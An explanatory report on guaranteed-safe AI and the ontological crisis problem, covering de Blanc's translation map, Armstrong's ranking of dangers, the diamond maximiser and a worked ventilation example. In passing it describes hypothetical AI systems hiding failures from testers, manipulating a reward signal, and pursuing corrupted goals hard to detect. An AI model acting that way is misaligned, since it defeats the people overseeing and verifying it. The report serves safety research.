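# World-model revision in guaranteed-safe AI and the ontological crisis problem

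## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and why does its safety depend on a vocabulary?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that try to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety, with evidence that other people can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and described the design its members share. Ben Goldhaber, one of the paper's seventeen authors, recalled in a podcast interview (*Guaranteed Safe AI?*, The Cognitive Revolution) that several of his co-authors had met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and noticed how far their separate research plans had converged.

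The shared design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of which states the world can be in and how an AI system's actions change them. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Its output includes a certificate, which is evidence that an outsider can check.

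The approach takes civil engineering as its example. Nora Ammann, another co-author, said in the same interview that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas an engineer today can put the chance of collapse over the next ten years at less than one in a million, provided that nobody loads the bridge with more than, say, three tons. The figures are illustrative. Ammann doubts that testing alone can give that level of assurance for AI, because a system might hide its failures from testers, and a powerful one would probably change the world enough to create situations they had not tried. People can use a model to reason about cases they have not observed.

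The three parts work together to check the AI system's actions before they are carried out. The system, which may be any kind of black box, proposes an action or a plan. The verifier uses the world model to predict the consequences, and the action goes ahead only if the chance of violating the specification is below a threshold that people have chosen. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, offered a self-driving car as an example, and Goldhaber accepted it. A neural network takes in camera images and proposes to accelerate and turn the wheel. The world model is Newtonian and consists of solid objects with positions and momenta. The specification limits how abruptly the car's motion may change, because a collision would change it abruptly. The verifier simulates the manoeuvre a few steps ahead in the model to check whether the car stays within the limit. If it does not, the car slows down or pulls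 over.

The passengers and everyone else on the road care about avoiding injury, but a Newtonian model contains masses and velocities and no injuries. Ammann described the specification as expressed "in the semantic language of the world model", so the car's specification has to describe harm indirectly, through something the model does contain.

In current AI research, "world model" usually means a representation inside the AI system. Zou (2026) discusses this sense in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. The term has a different meaning in guaranteed-safe AI, where Ammann asks listeners to think of the world model as separate from the system whose actions it helps to judge. Ideally, human experts can read the world model and object to parts of it.

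### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues turns the design into mathematics. Let S be the set of states and A the set of actions open to the AI system. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A world model M takes a state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state:

M(s, a) ⊆ Δ(S),

where Δ(S) stands for all probability distributions over S. Modellers who know the odds exactly supply a set with one member. If they know only that a valve fails somewhere between once in a thousand uses and once in a hundred, the set contains every distribution in that range.

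A specification φ assigns a number to each pair of a policy and a model:

φ(π, M) ∈ [0, 1].

One can read φ(π, M) as the probability that the policy π meets the requirement in the model M, or as the lowest such probability if M allows several distributions. The verifier estimates this number and, at best, proves a lower bound on it. The definition has no symbol for the world itself. Everything in it refers to the set S, either directly or through M, and people choose S.

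In a toy example of this definition, a controller at a road junction gives a waiting car a green light and keeps the cross street on red until the car has gone. The model has four states: car waiting, car crossing, car gone, and collision. A waiting car starts to cross. In each second after that, it leaves the junction with probability 0.25, or a driver on the cross street runs the red light and hits it, with a probability that the engineers know only to be at most 0.00001. Otherwise the car is still crossing. The specification is the probability that no collision ever happens.

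To certify a bound, attach a number to each state: 1 to "collision", 0 to "car gone", and 0.00004 to "waiting" and "crossing". A checker now has to confirm only that no state's number is smaller than the average of the numbers one step later, weighted by their probabilities. For "crossing", in the worst case, that average is

0.00001 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.74999 × 0.00004 = 0.0000399996,

which is just under 0.00004. For "waiting" the two numbers are equal. It follows that the chance of a collision is at most 4 in 100,000, so φ is at least 0.99996. Finding suitable numbers can take a great deal of computing in a large model, but checking them takes arithmetic. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed certificates from the same elementary theory of fixed points for Markov decision processes, which are models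 like this one with a single known distribution for each state and action. They also wrote a certificate checker and proved the checker itself correct.

The certificate in the toy case is a list of numbers, one for each state, so it has no entries for a different set of states.

### Safe relative to the model

Specialists in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, have long known that such proofs are conditional. Lecture slides in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* describe model-based verification as "only as good as the model of the system". The same condition applies to current work on robots and software agents. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that a program proven to meet a correct specification can still act unsafely if the observed state is wrong or an action has a different effect from the one modelled.

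The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave the classic account of why in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The paper opens with the night of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which its designers had not foreseen. Officials doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith argued that proving the warning system correct would not have prevented the alarm, because a proof of correctness relates a program to a model. Whether the model fits the world is a separate question, and Smith held that there was no theory of that relation.

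Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer to this. Ammann argued that every safety claim about an AI system rests on assumptions about the world, and that a written world model at least lets critics find those assumptions. Some versions of the design add a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model. This is a real improvement on a black box with a good test record, but it works best for assumptions that can be stated in the model's own terms. Two examples in Smith's paper show why that limitation matters.

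Both are about traffic lights. Smith once saw a tractor get into trouble at a junction because it was slower than the control system allowed for, and the cross street's light turned green when the tractor was halfway over. Bicycles contain too little iron to set off the metal detectors under the road that trigger the lights.

The tractor shows that the model has the wrong value for the time a vehicle needs to cross. Engineers can correct that value and run the verifier again without changing the specification. Correcting a value doesn't help with the cyclist, because the model has no cyclists in it. In the toy junction above, a person on a bicycle in the middle of the road corresponds to none of the four states, or perhaps, by default, to "car gone". The certificate is still valid, but it bounds only the chance of a collision with a car, because that is all "collision" can mean in the model.

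In computer science, an ontology is the set of states, objects and variables that a model uses to describe the world. The ontology of Smith's traffic lights consists of pieces of metal above a detector and the time they take to move. Smith wrote that anyone who builds a model conceives of the world "in a certain delimited way", and thought this was unavoidable because a model that left nothing out would be too complicated to act on.

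### What the vocabulary has to contain

Specifications consist largely of predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of states, such as "a person is harmed" or "the car has crossed the line". Mathematically, a predicate on S is a subset of S, the set of states for which it is true. If the model represents two situations as the same state, every predicate therefore has the same value for both, however different they are for the people in them.

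This is why Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to describe the world finely enough to express the safety specification. The requirement makes the choice of S very important. Goldhaber mentioned the rule that a car should not cross a double yellow line, and the exception that it should cross if there is a person in the road. The rule needs a model that includes lines, and the exception needs one that also includes people. To specify "no one is harmed", the modellers must find states that separate every harmful outcome from every harmless one, and Goldhaber was unsure whether anybody can encode harm to a human in a meaningful way. A coarse model can still be used safely, because a verifier can refuse anything it cannot rule out as harmful. But when DNA orders are screened for dangerous pathogens, Ammann explained, a crude enough model of toxicity leaves every order uncertain, so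 the laboratory may synthesise nothing.

How readable the vocabulary is depends on how people build the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Higher levels support more confidence in the guarantee and are usually harder to reach. Learned simulators, which are neural networks trained to predict what happens next, rank low. Their variables are internal quantities of the network, and there may be nobody who can say which of them stand for a person. Accurate predictions do not make up for this. Yu (2026) surveyed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in the model's state or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when developers update the model.

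Causal models that human experts have audited are at a higher level. They have named variables and specify the probability of each one given its causes, so a toxicologist can dispute the part about toxicity. Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics are higher still. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows for every behaviour the detailed one can show. Ammann thought this level might be feasible for hardware components, such as tamper-resistant chips, and expected builders to mix levels, being rigorous where they can and allowing wider margins of uncertainty elsewhere.

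The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. The kind that matters most for what follows combines explicit logical structure with learned predicates. A person might write the rule "never take an action after which someone is harmed" in formal logic and leave "harmed" to a classifier trained on human judgements. Nobody then has to define harm, but the specification still depends on the model, because the classifier takes the model's states as input and was trained on states of that form.

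Even when the world model doesn't change, it is hard to write a specification that captures the intended meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications usually produces well-formed formulas, but that these often mean the wrong thing. Verification doesn't catch this error, because it checks the plan only against the formula it is given.

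World models also change. Labenz asked about an AI system whose job is scientific discovery. If its task is to improve the world model, "how does the current world model govern that?" Ammann replied that a brilliant and unexpected move in the board game Go does not undermine a model of the Go board, and that a model of a power grid or a nuclear plant should carry extra uncertainty at its edges, where the system meets everything the modellers left out. Both points are sound, but they take the board or the plant as given. Some researchers now want the model to change routinely. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they interact with their surroundings and, at the same time, build the symbolic abstraction on which verification operates. The states that a specification refers to could therefore change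 over time.

People may refine or replace a world model after they have written a specification in its terms and proved that an AI system meets it. What happens then to the specification and the proof? Researchers on Friendly AI, an early programme for building AI with beneficial goals, described a problem they called an ontological crisis, in which a goal defined in one model of the world is not well defined in the model that replaces it. Is this the same problem?

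## What was the ontological crisis problem in Friendly AI research?

Friendly AI researchers, whose leading figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own program many times, and they wanted its goals to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of at least one corruption after a million rewrites is about 63%. Testing can make the risk per rewrite small but can't eliminate it, while a proof adds no such risk as long as its axioms are true. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) gave this as the reason for wanting something like proof.

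The theorem they hoped for was about the AI's own reasoning. It would show, roughly, that the AI would approve only successors that pursue the same goals, but not that those goals are good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had already described how people could wipe out humanity by building an AI that provably preserves some abstract property as it improves itself, without knowing how to choose a property that does what they think it does.

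The theorem also leaves open whether the goal still means anything. A reader of the tiling announcement sketched an AI with an unalterable supergoal and a changing database of beliefs, then noticed that the supergoal makes sense only given certain beliefs. If the goal is "keep people healthy" and a later model has no variable for people, the proof that the goal has stayed the same is still correct, but nothing in the model corresponds to the goal.

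### De Blanc's translation map

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) named the problem and proposed a method for addressing it. De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He considers an agent with a model of its environment and a utility function, which assigns each state of the model a number for how desirable it is. Programmers who write the utility function by hand need a model they understand. An agent that could never improve on that model would not be very powerful, but once it adopts a better one, its utility function does not cover the new model's states.

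De Blanc's first example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the utility function does too. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The region is as warm as before, but the agent can no longer work out how desirable the region's state is.

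One way to avoid this is to define the goal on percepts, the signals from the agent's sensors, because the set of possible signals stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the numbers on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects that the agent may try to manipulate. An agent that only had to make a thermometer show 20 degrees could hold it over a candle.

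De Blanc therefore looked for a systematic way to translate the utility function. He considered only models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probability of each new state depends on the action and the previous state, while the probability of each reading depends only on the current state. The actions and the possible readings are fixed, so an old and a new model can differ only in their hidden states and these probabilities. Each model consists of a transition matrix Tˣ for every action x and a sensor matrix A. Each column of a matrix gives the probability distribution over next states or readings for one current state.

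The translation map f assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. (De Blanc calls this map φ, but Dalrymple and colleagues use that letter for a specification.) If u is the old utility function, written as a row of numbers, the new utility function is the matrix product uf. The utility of a new state is an average of the old states' utilities, weighted by how closely the new state corresponds to each old one.

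De Blanc wanted f to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for the names, f should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He expected a near match because both models describe the same reality and should therefore resemble each other. That is plausible for two floor plans of one building, but less so for classical and quantum physics, which predict the same thermometer reading but share few basic objects.

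To measure the match, he added a second map, g, from old states to new ones, and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. Computer scientists call a relation of this kind a bisimulation. Take a new state, translate it into the old model with f, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back with g. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the quantity to minimise is

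Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ g T₀ˣ f) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ f T₁ˣ g) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ f) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ g).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over columns. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero if the two are equal, and it grows without limit as q's probability for something that really happens approaches zero. (The formula in the paper has one map too many in each sensor term, so the matrix dimensions do not fit. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

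### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on one example, in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the matrix for "right", the first column is (0, 1, 0, 0), because a step right from the first cell leads to the second, and the last is (0, 0, 0, 1), because the wall stops the agent. The columns of the sensor matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The agent's goal is to stand at the right end.

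The agent now discovers that the corridor has five cells. The five-cell matrices follow the same pattern, with three interior cells that look alike to the sensor. De Blanc thought the agent should intuitively still go to the right end or perhaps, less plausibly, to the cell next to it.

He searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this translation map f:

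| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the right end, as it should. The sensor terms match the new ends to the old ones, since only the old right end produces the reading "right end". The new middle cell has no counterpart, and the map divides it almost equally between the two old interior cells.

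The return map g is less tidy:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

De Blanc remarked that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is fair for the old corridor, whose second and third cells return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. But the new corridor's middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as the second cell (0.360) or the fourth (0.355).

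The change from four cells to five is a replacement, meaning that the old states can no longer be recovered exactly from the new ones. In a refinement, by contrast, the new model splits the old states, and each new state still belongs to one old state. If the agent had discovered that each of its four cells had a left half and a right half, f would have contained only zeros and ones.

### A ban in the longer corridor

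De Blanc translated a goal to be maximised. A safety specification is more likely to contain a prohibition, which his map can also translate. The calculations that follow are original to this report.

The rule "never enter the second cell" is the predicate (0, 1, 0, 0) on the old states, where 1 marks a forbidden cell. Multiplying by f gives (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), which still bans the second cell but also puts half a ban on the middle one.

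An agent that maximises expected utility can weigh half a penalty against whatever it gains in the middle cell. A yes-or-no rule can't weigh 0.503 in this way, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. The agent must stay out of the middle cell if every cell with a number above zero is off limits, but it may go in if only cells close to 1 are. A cut-off at one half closes the middle cell by a margin of 0.003, but only by accident. The corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of de Blanc's map fits exactly as well, and it gives the middle cell 0.496, which leaves the cell open.

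A further difficulty arises if the agent enters the middle cell twice. If the 0.503 reflects uncertainty about which old cell the middle one really is, the probability that the agent has broken the rule is still 0.503. If each visit is a separate draw, the probability is about 0.75. De Blanc's map gives one distribution per state and doesn't specify which interpretation is right, but a verifier needs that information to bound the probability of ever breaking the rule.

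The even split comes from the choice of divergence. The more of the middle cell the map assigns to the old second cell, the better it predicts steps to the right and the worse it predicts steps to the left. Kullback-Leibler divergence penalizes very bad predictions so heavily that the best compromise is near an even split. If one instead adds up the misplaced probability and leaves g unchanged, the gains and losses cancel, and every division between the two old cells scores the same. In a 2011 forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader asked why de Blanc had used this divergence, a choice that clearly matters for a safety rule. Another reader considered the search for an algorithm "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing an ontology involves so many philosophical problems.

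A better measure of distance wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the engineers had closed the second cell because there is a hole in its floor. Neither model includes information about whether that hole is in the middle cell of the longer corridor. De Blanc required the map to depend only on the structure of the models, so no map of his kind can show where the hole is, although someone could find out by inspecting the building.

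### Does the translated goal have the right shape?

A critic of the paper argued in 2013 that de Blanc was solving a harder problem than he needed to, because the evidence that leads a scientist to a new model usually also suggests how to translate the old model into the new one. Special relativity, for example, changed the range of possible velocities and also supplied the rule for combining them. The argument is persuasive for physics and even more so for models that engineers revise deliberately, because they can record how the old variables relate to the new ones when they make the change.

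The critic's main objection applies even when the map is perfect. In the example, a robot lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and prefers higher numbers. It then learns that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. The translated utility function gives the same value to all ten positions that replace an old one. Positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so the robot has no reason to go from 90 to 99, though its designers would presumably have wanted it to. A commenter replied that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic and can therefore change smoothly from state to state. That is true in general, but in this example each new position belongs to exactly one old position.

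The proposed remedy was to consider all utility functions whose average over each group of ten equals the old value, and choose the one that best fits higher-order preferences. These might favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. The critic did not think mathematics could supply these preferences. If a robot is cautious about one resource and then discovers another, there is no correct level of caution about the second unless its designers have thought about such cases.

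Prohibitions are easier in this respect. If an old state has the value 1 for "forbidden" and no new value may exceed 1, the parts of that state can average 1 only if every part is forbidden. So the staircase, though a serious defect in a goal, is what one would want in a ban, at least if the new model is a refinement.

### What an agent does without a translation

In 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong classified what can happen when the translation is bad or doesn't exist. His example was an agent whose goal is to maximise pleasure over time and which then learns about relativity. Depending on how it reinterprets "time", it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

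Rao Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reproduces Armstrong's ranking of the dangers. An AI that can no longer understand anything about the world is harmless, but Armstrong thought this very unlikely, since the AI's own discoveries would have caused the crisis. If the utility function is so scrambled that nothing the AI does can affect it, the danger is low. If it is scrambled and the AI can still affect it, the danger is very high, though people may notice that something is wrong. The worst case is a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise, because the change is hard to detect, and a function with a little noise is only slightly better.

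The order reflects Armstrong's judgement, and commenters disputed parts of it. One doubted that an AI with little influence over its utility would be passive, since it might gather resources in case it later gained some influence. The useful part of the ranking is its emphasis on detection, since people will notice a goal that fails completely but may miss the flaw in one that is 90% right.

Another comment on Armstrong's post challenged the premise. Suppose programmers give an AI a prior, meaning its initial probabilities for different hypotheses about the world, and write its utility function in the same ontology. The AI can never leave that ontology, because every hypothesis it can consider is stated in those terms. When the evidence no longer fits, it becomes increasingly confused or builds an elaborate explanation from the old objects. Its utility function still applies, so there is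 no crisis from the AI's point of view, but the function may no longer correspond to the world as its designers intended.

Yudkowsky (2015) later worked through such a case in *Diamond maximizer*, which asks how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it seems to have a crisp physical definition (carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms), which avoids disputes about human values. His article *Ontology identification problem*, written for Arbital, an online encyclopedia he had started, explains why the task is still hard. We may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and even if we do, we may not know how to find them in the agent's model. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensor readings, and there is no general rule for determining from such a program how many diamonds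 the world contains.

The article then describes a hypothetical variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Its programmers can count the diamonds in any of them. The real universe is not among them because it obeys nuclear and quantum physics. When AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that it is in a classical universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the supposed universe outside the computer, and what it would do in ours is hard to predict.

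Another reaction, the common-sense one, is to decide that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons and keep making diamonds. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and says there are no candidate formulas for it. He either overlooked de Blanc's map or thought it too limited to count. He also expected the problem to arise well before an AI discovered new physics, because the AI would first find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

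### Deciding what the old words should mean

Some cases of rebinding call for a judgement about values as well as technical work. After discovering neutrons, the diamond maximiser has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with the question whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know all about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal, because we formed the category "person" without such cases in mind. The AI could ask its programmers, but this helps only if it can still find them. If its instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, it could have the same trouble with "programmer" as with "diamond".

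Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for people in this position. If X turns out to consist of Y, Yudkowsky recommends that we value Y as we valued X, unless there is some reason not to. Suppose we valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. By default, we would value that motion rather than conclude that heat does not exist and stop caring. Yudkowsky explicitly presents this as a norm. Consistency does not require it, since an agent that stops valuing warmth is as consistent as one that comes to value moving particles.

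The default can be hard to apply. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether both kinds inherit the value. The default can also be wrong. Suppose people had adopted the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and had concluded that caloric was what mattered. When the theory failed, they could look for the nearest thing to caloric in the new physics, perhaps electricity, but it would be more sensible to go back to the feeling of warmth from which they had started. De Blanc's method has no equivalent step. It looks for the best structural match between the old model and the new one, regardless of why the goal was written in the old terms.

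Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, doubted that people know how to do this for their own values. His example is a robot that collects loose change around the house, until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is written for objects with shapes and colours, so it raises an error when given particles, and the robot crashes. People also know about particles, but according to Dai we avoid this problem because we don't really replace our model. We still think in terms of ourselves, other people and inanimate things, and use physics for particular calculations, so we never have to say which movements of particles amount to pain.

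Dai called this clever but didn't expect it to last in a future where minds can be copied or merged. He also raised the possibility that no principled translation exists. One commenter thought the problem was instead that too many translations exist, because requiring the robot to still collect change in ordinary houses rules out very few of them. The corridor example supports this view, since several maps agree about the right end but disagree about the middle cell.

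How common ontological crises are depends on what counts as one. LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Dai disagreed, arguing that a world of people and things is not very different from one that also has gods, whereas a world of particles is. In a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu argues that these crises are not a single problem that one method could solve, and sorts the cases by what a solution would require.

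In the easiest cases, the new model is more detailed and a bridge law connects it to the old one, as when physicists identify heat with molecular motion. The problem is harder when one old category corresponds to many different arrangements in the new model. Pärnpuu's example is pain, because different patterns of brain activity can all be pain. The hardest cases involve theories whose concepts do not correspond, such as mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's. More data would not be enough in these cases, because an agent would have to understand both theories.

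In a second group of cases, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. Pärnpuu enlarges de Blanc's corridor into a grid whose first row is longer than the rest. The agent is in the second row and can only move left and right, so it is unclear what "go to the right end" requires. Social concepts also change. A medical AI with a purely biological definition of a human being might harm a patient with artificial organs. The thesis proposes no algorithm and tests nothing, and Pärnpuu acknowledges that real cases usually mix several kinds. But the division is helpful because it shows that most of the famous examples from physics are among the harder cases.

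### How far the work got

De Blanc described his work as a starting point. He said his method was ad hoc and required too much computation for large models, and he left continuous models, changes of sensors and differences in the length of time steps to others. Later discussions clarified the problem considerably but produced no general method. Pärnpuu noted in 2016 that the problem was not yet a practical one, because programmers still controlled any changes to a system's representation of the world. Others looked for concepts that different models would share, an idea that the later theory of natural latents develops.

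Recent work on related questions mostly sets a weaker requirement. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reviews research on value-equivalent models, which may be inaccurate but still lead to good plans. Someone planning a drive across town can leave out the bicycle paths, because cars can't use them and the route will be the same. Checking that the route stays the same is a sensible test for a route-planning model, but a model used to judge safety has to pass a different test, because leaving out the cyclists may not change the route either.

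Some readers thought the problem was artificial from the start. In comments on the Arbital article, one argued that an AI which had learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same ability to recognise programmers under a new physical theory. On this view, the difficulty arises only if people write a model of the world by hand and define "diamond" in its terms, and the commenter believed everyone already agreed that this was a dead end for real systems. The criticism has some merit when applied to the diamond maximiser. But guaranteed-safe AI, at least in the versions that offer the strongest guarantees, depends on people writing a world model by hand and defining "harm" in its terms.

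## What breaks in a safety specification when the world model changes?

Dalrymple and colleagues define a specification φ only for world models that share one set of states S. If engineers revise their model and the new one, M′, has a different set of states, then φ(π, M′) is undefined.

The revision affects the policy π less. The full definition also includes a set of observations, and a policy chooses its actions from past observations and actions, without using S. As long as the sensors and controls stay the same, the AI system can run exactly as before, but its owners can no longer say that it is safe in the world as they now describe it.

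Starting with an S large enough for any later model doesn't easily avoid this, because φ would need a value for every model on that larger set, and people would have to decide how the rule applies to distinctions that nobody had drawn yet. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early outline of a design in this family, similarly depends on the hypothesis that people can find understandable features of a world model's trajectories (its possible courses of events) that together indicate safety. Even if such features exist in one model, people may have to look for them again in the next.

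### New numbers in the old vocabulary

How much damage a revision does depends on what kind of revision it is, and an invented example makes the differences easier to see. A controller manages the air in an office building and must keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) in every occupied room. It can let in outdoor air, or it can pass air through a scrubber, a device that absorbs the gas. The engineers' model treats each room as well mixed, so a room has a single concentration c, which changes according to

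V · dc/dt = G + Q · (s − c).

V is the volume of the room, G the amount of carbon dioxide that people breathe out per hour, Q the airflow and s the carbon dioxide concentration in the supplied air. Ten people each breathe out 18 litres an hour, so G is 0.18 cubic metres an hour. The controller supplies 300 cubic metres of air an hour, scrubbed to 300 ppm, which is cleaner than outdoor air. The concentration settles at s + G/Q = 300 + 600 = 900 ppm, and the verifier certifies that the controller meets the limit.

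Now suppose the engineers measure people's breathing again. If their model allowed for 15 to 20 litres per person, the certificate already covers a worst case of 967 ppm, and a new figure of 19 litres changes nothing. A figure of 22 litres gives 1,033 ppm. The certificate is still a correct proof about the old model, but the building no longer satisfies that model's assumptions, so the engineers run the verifier again, find that the old airflow fails, and raise it to 320 cubic metres. The specification has a value throughout and still means what the engineers intended. The slow tractor at Smith's junction needed the same kind of repair.

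### Two halves of a room

A better model divides the room into two halves. The scrubbed air enters the southern half, which stays at 300 ppm. Half of that air leaves through a vent there, and the rest drifts into the northern half, where all ten people sit, and leaves through a second vent. The northern half receives only 150 cubic metres of this air an hour, so it settles at 300 + 1,200 = 1,500 ppm, though the average for the room is still 900 ppm.

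The room meets the limit if "the room's concentration" means the average, but far exceeds it if the phrase means the maximum. The old specification doesn't determine which meaning applies, because the average and the maximum were always equal in the old model. Any formula that gives the right answer when both halves have the same concentration agrees with the old rule in every case the old model could describe.

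Although this is a refinement, which should be the easy kind of change for a prohibition, somebody still has to decide which old state each new one belongs to. The room at 1,500 and 300 ppm could count as a version of the old state "900" or "1,500".

There is a good technical reason to choose 900, the average. Adding up the flows into and out of the two halves shows that the average obeys the old equation exactly at every moment, while the maximum does not. A translation map like de Blanc's, which is chosen for agreement between the two models' predictions, would probably favour the average for the same reason. The old certificate then carries over too and correctly proves that the average stays below 1,000 ppm, but nobody in the room is breathing air at the average concentration.

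Michael Devitt's *Reference* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises Hartry Field's argument that "mass", as Newtonians used it, partially referred to both of the quantities that relativity distinguishes, proper mass and relativistic mass, and did not definitely refer to either. One could say the same of "the room's concentration". On this view there is no hidden fact about what the engineers meant, so they have to make a decision.

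Work on rational belief supports the same point. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Reverse Bayesianism, which requires people who become aware of new possibilities to keep the ratios between certain of their old probabilities, and endorses a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have a probability of one half. Then it occurs to you that Bob may have a flatmate. If the old ratios stay fixed, the two statements must remain equally probable, so the probability that the flatmate is singing must be zero, which is absurd. "Bob" and "a tenant" picked out the same cases until you thought of the flatmate, just as the average and the maximum did until the engineers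 divided the room.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes Mahtani's cases to show that such a change has two stages, in which people first revise the possibilities they recognise and then extend their beliefs to them. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. Verification seems to divide in the same way, because engineers have to decide what the old words refer to in the new model before they can usefully run the verifier again.

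Steele and Stefánsson go further in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, arguing that growing awareness is best understood as replacing the whole space of possibilities, because a person's understanding of the old propositions and how they relate to one another changes too. That fits the divided room well, but it is too sweeping as a guide for engineers. A new model that distinguished rooms by carpet colour, for example, would not affect any interpretation of the carbon dioxide rule.

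Even a relevant distinction can be harmless. Suppose a ceiling fan keeps the two halves of the room within 100 ppm of each other. The maximum is then at most 50 ppm above the average, so a room with an average of 900 ppm meets the limit on either reading. Engineers can run the verifier once for each plausible reading and choose between them only if the results differ, but this doesn't cover readings they haven't thought of.

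### A hazard the old model lacked

When wildfire smoke reaches the building one summer, the engineers add the level of fine particles to their model. This is also a refinement by Pettigrew's definition, since it splits "900 ppm" into "900 ppm with clean air" and "900 ppm with smoke". He contrasts refinement with expansion, in which someone recognises a possibility that is not a version of any old one. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a person who expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. The person refines these possibilities by realising that the dialogue may be easy or difficult, and expands them by realising that the film may be a drama. Adding the cyclist to the model of Smith's junction is an expansion, and the rule about collisions has no value for cyclists until somebody supplies one.

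Adding a smoke variable to the world model causes no such gap. Every word in the specification keeps its meaning, and the carbon dioxide rule carries over without ambiguity because one can ignore the new variable. If the smoke doesn't affect how carbon dioxide moves, the certificate carries over too.

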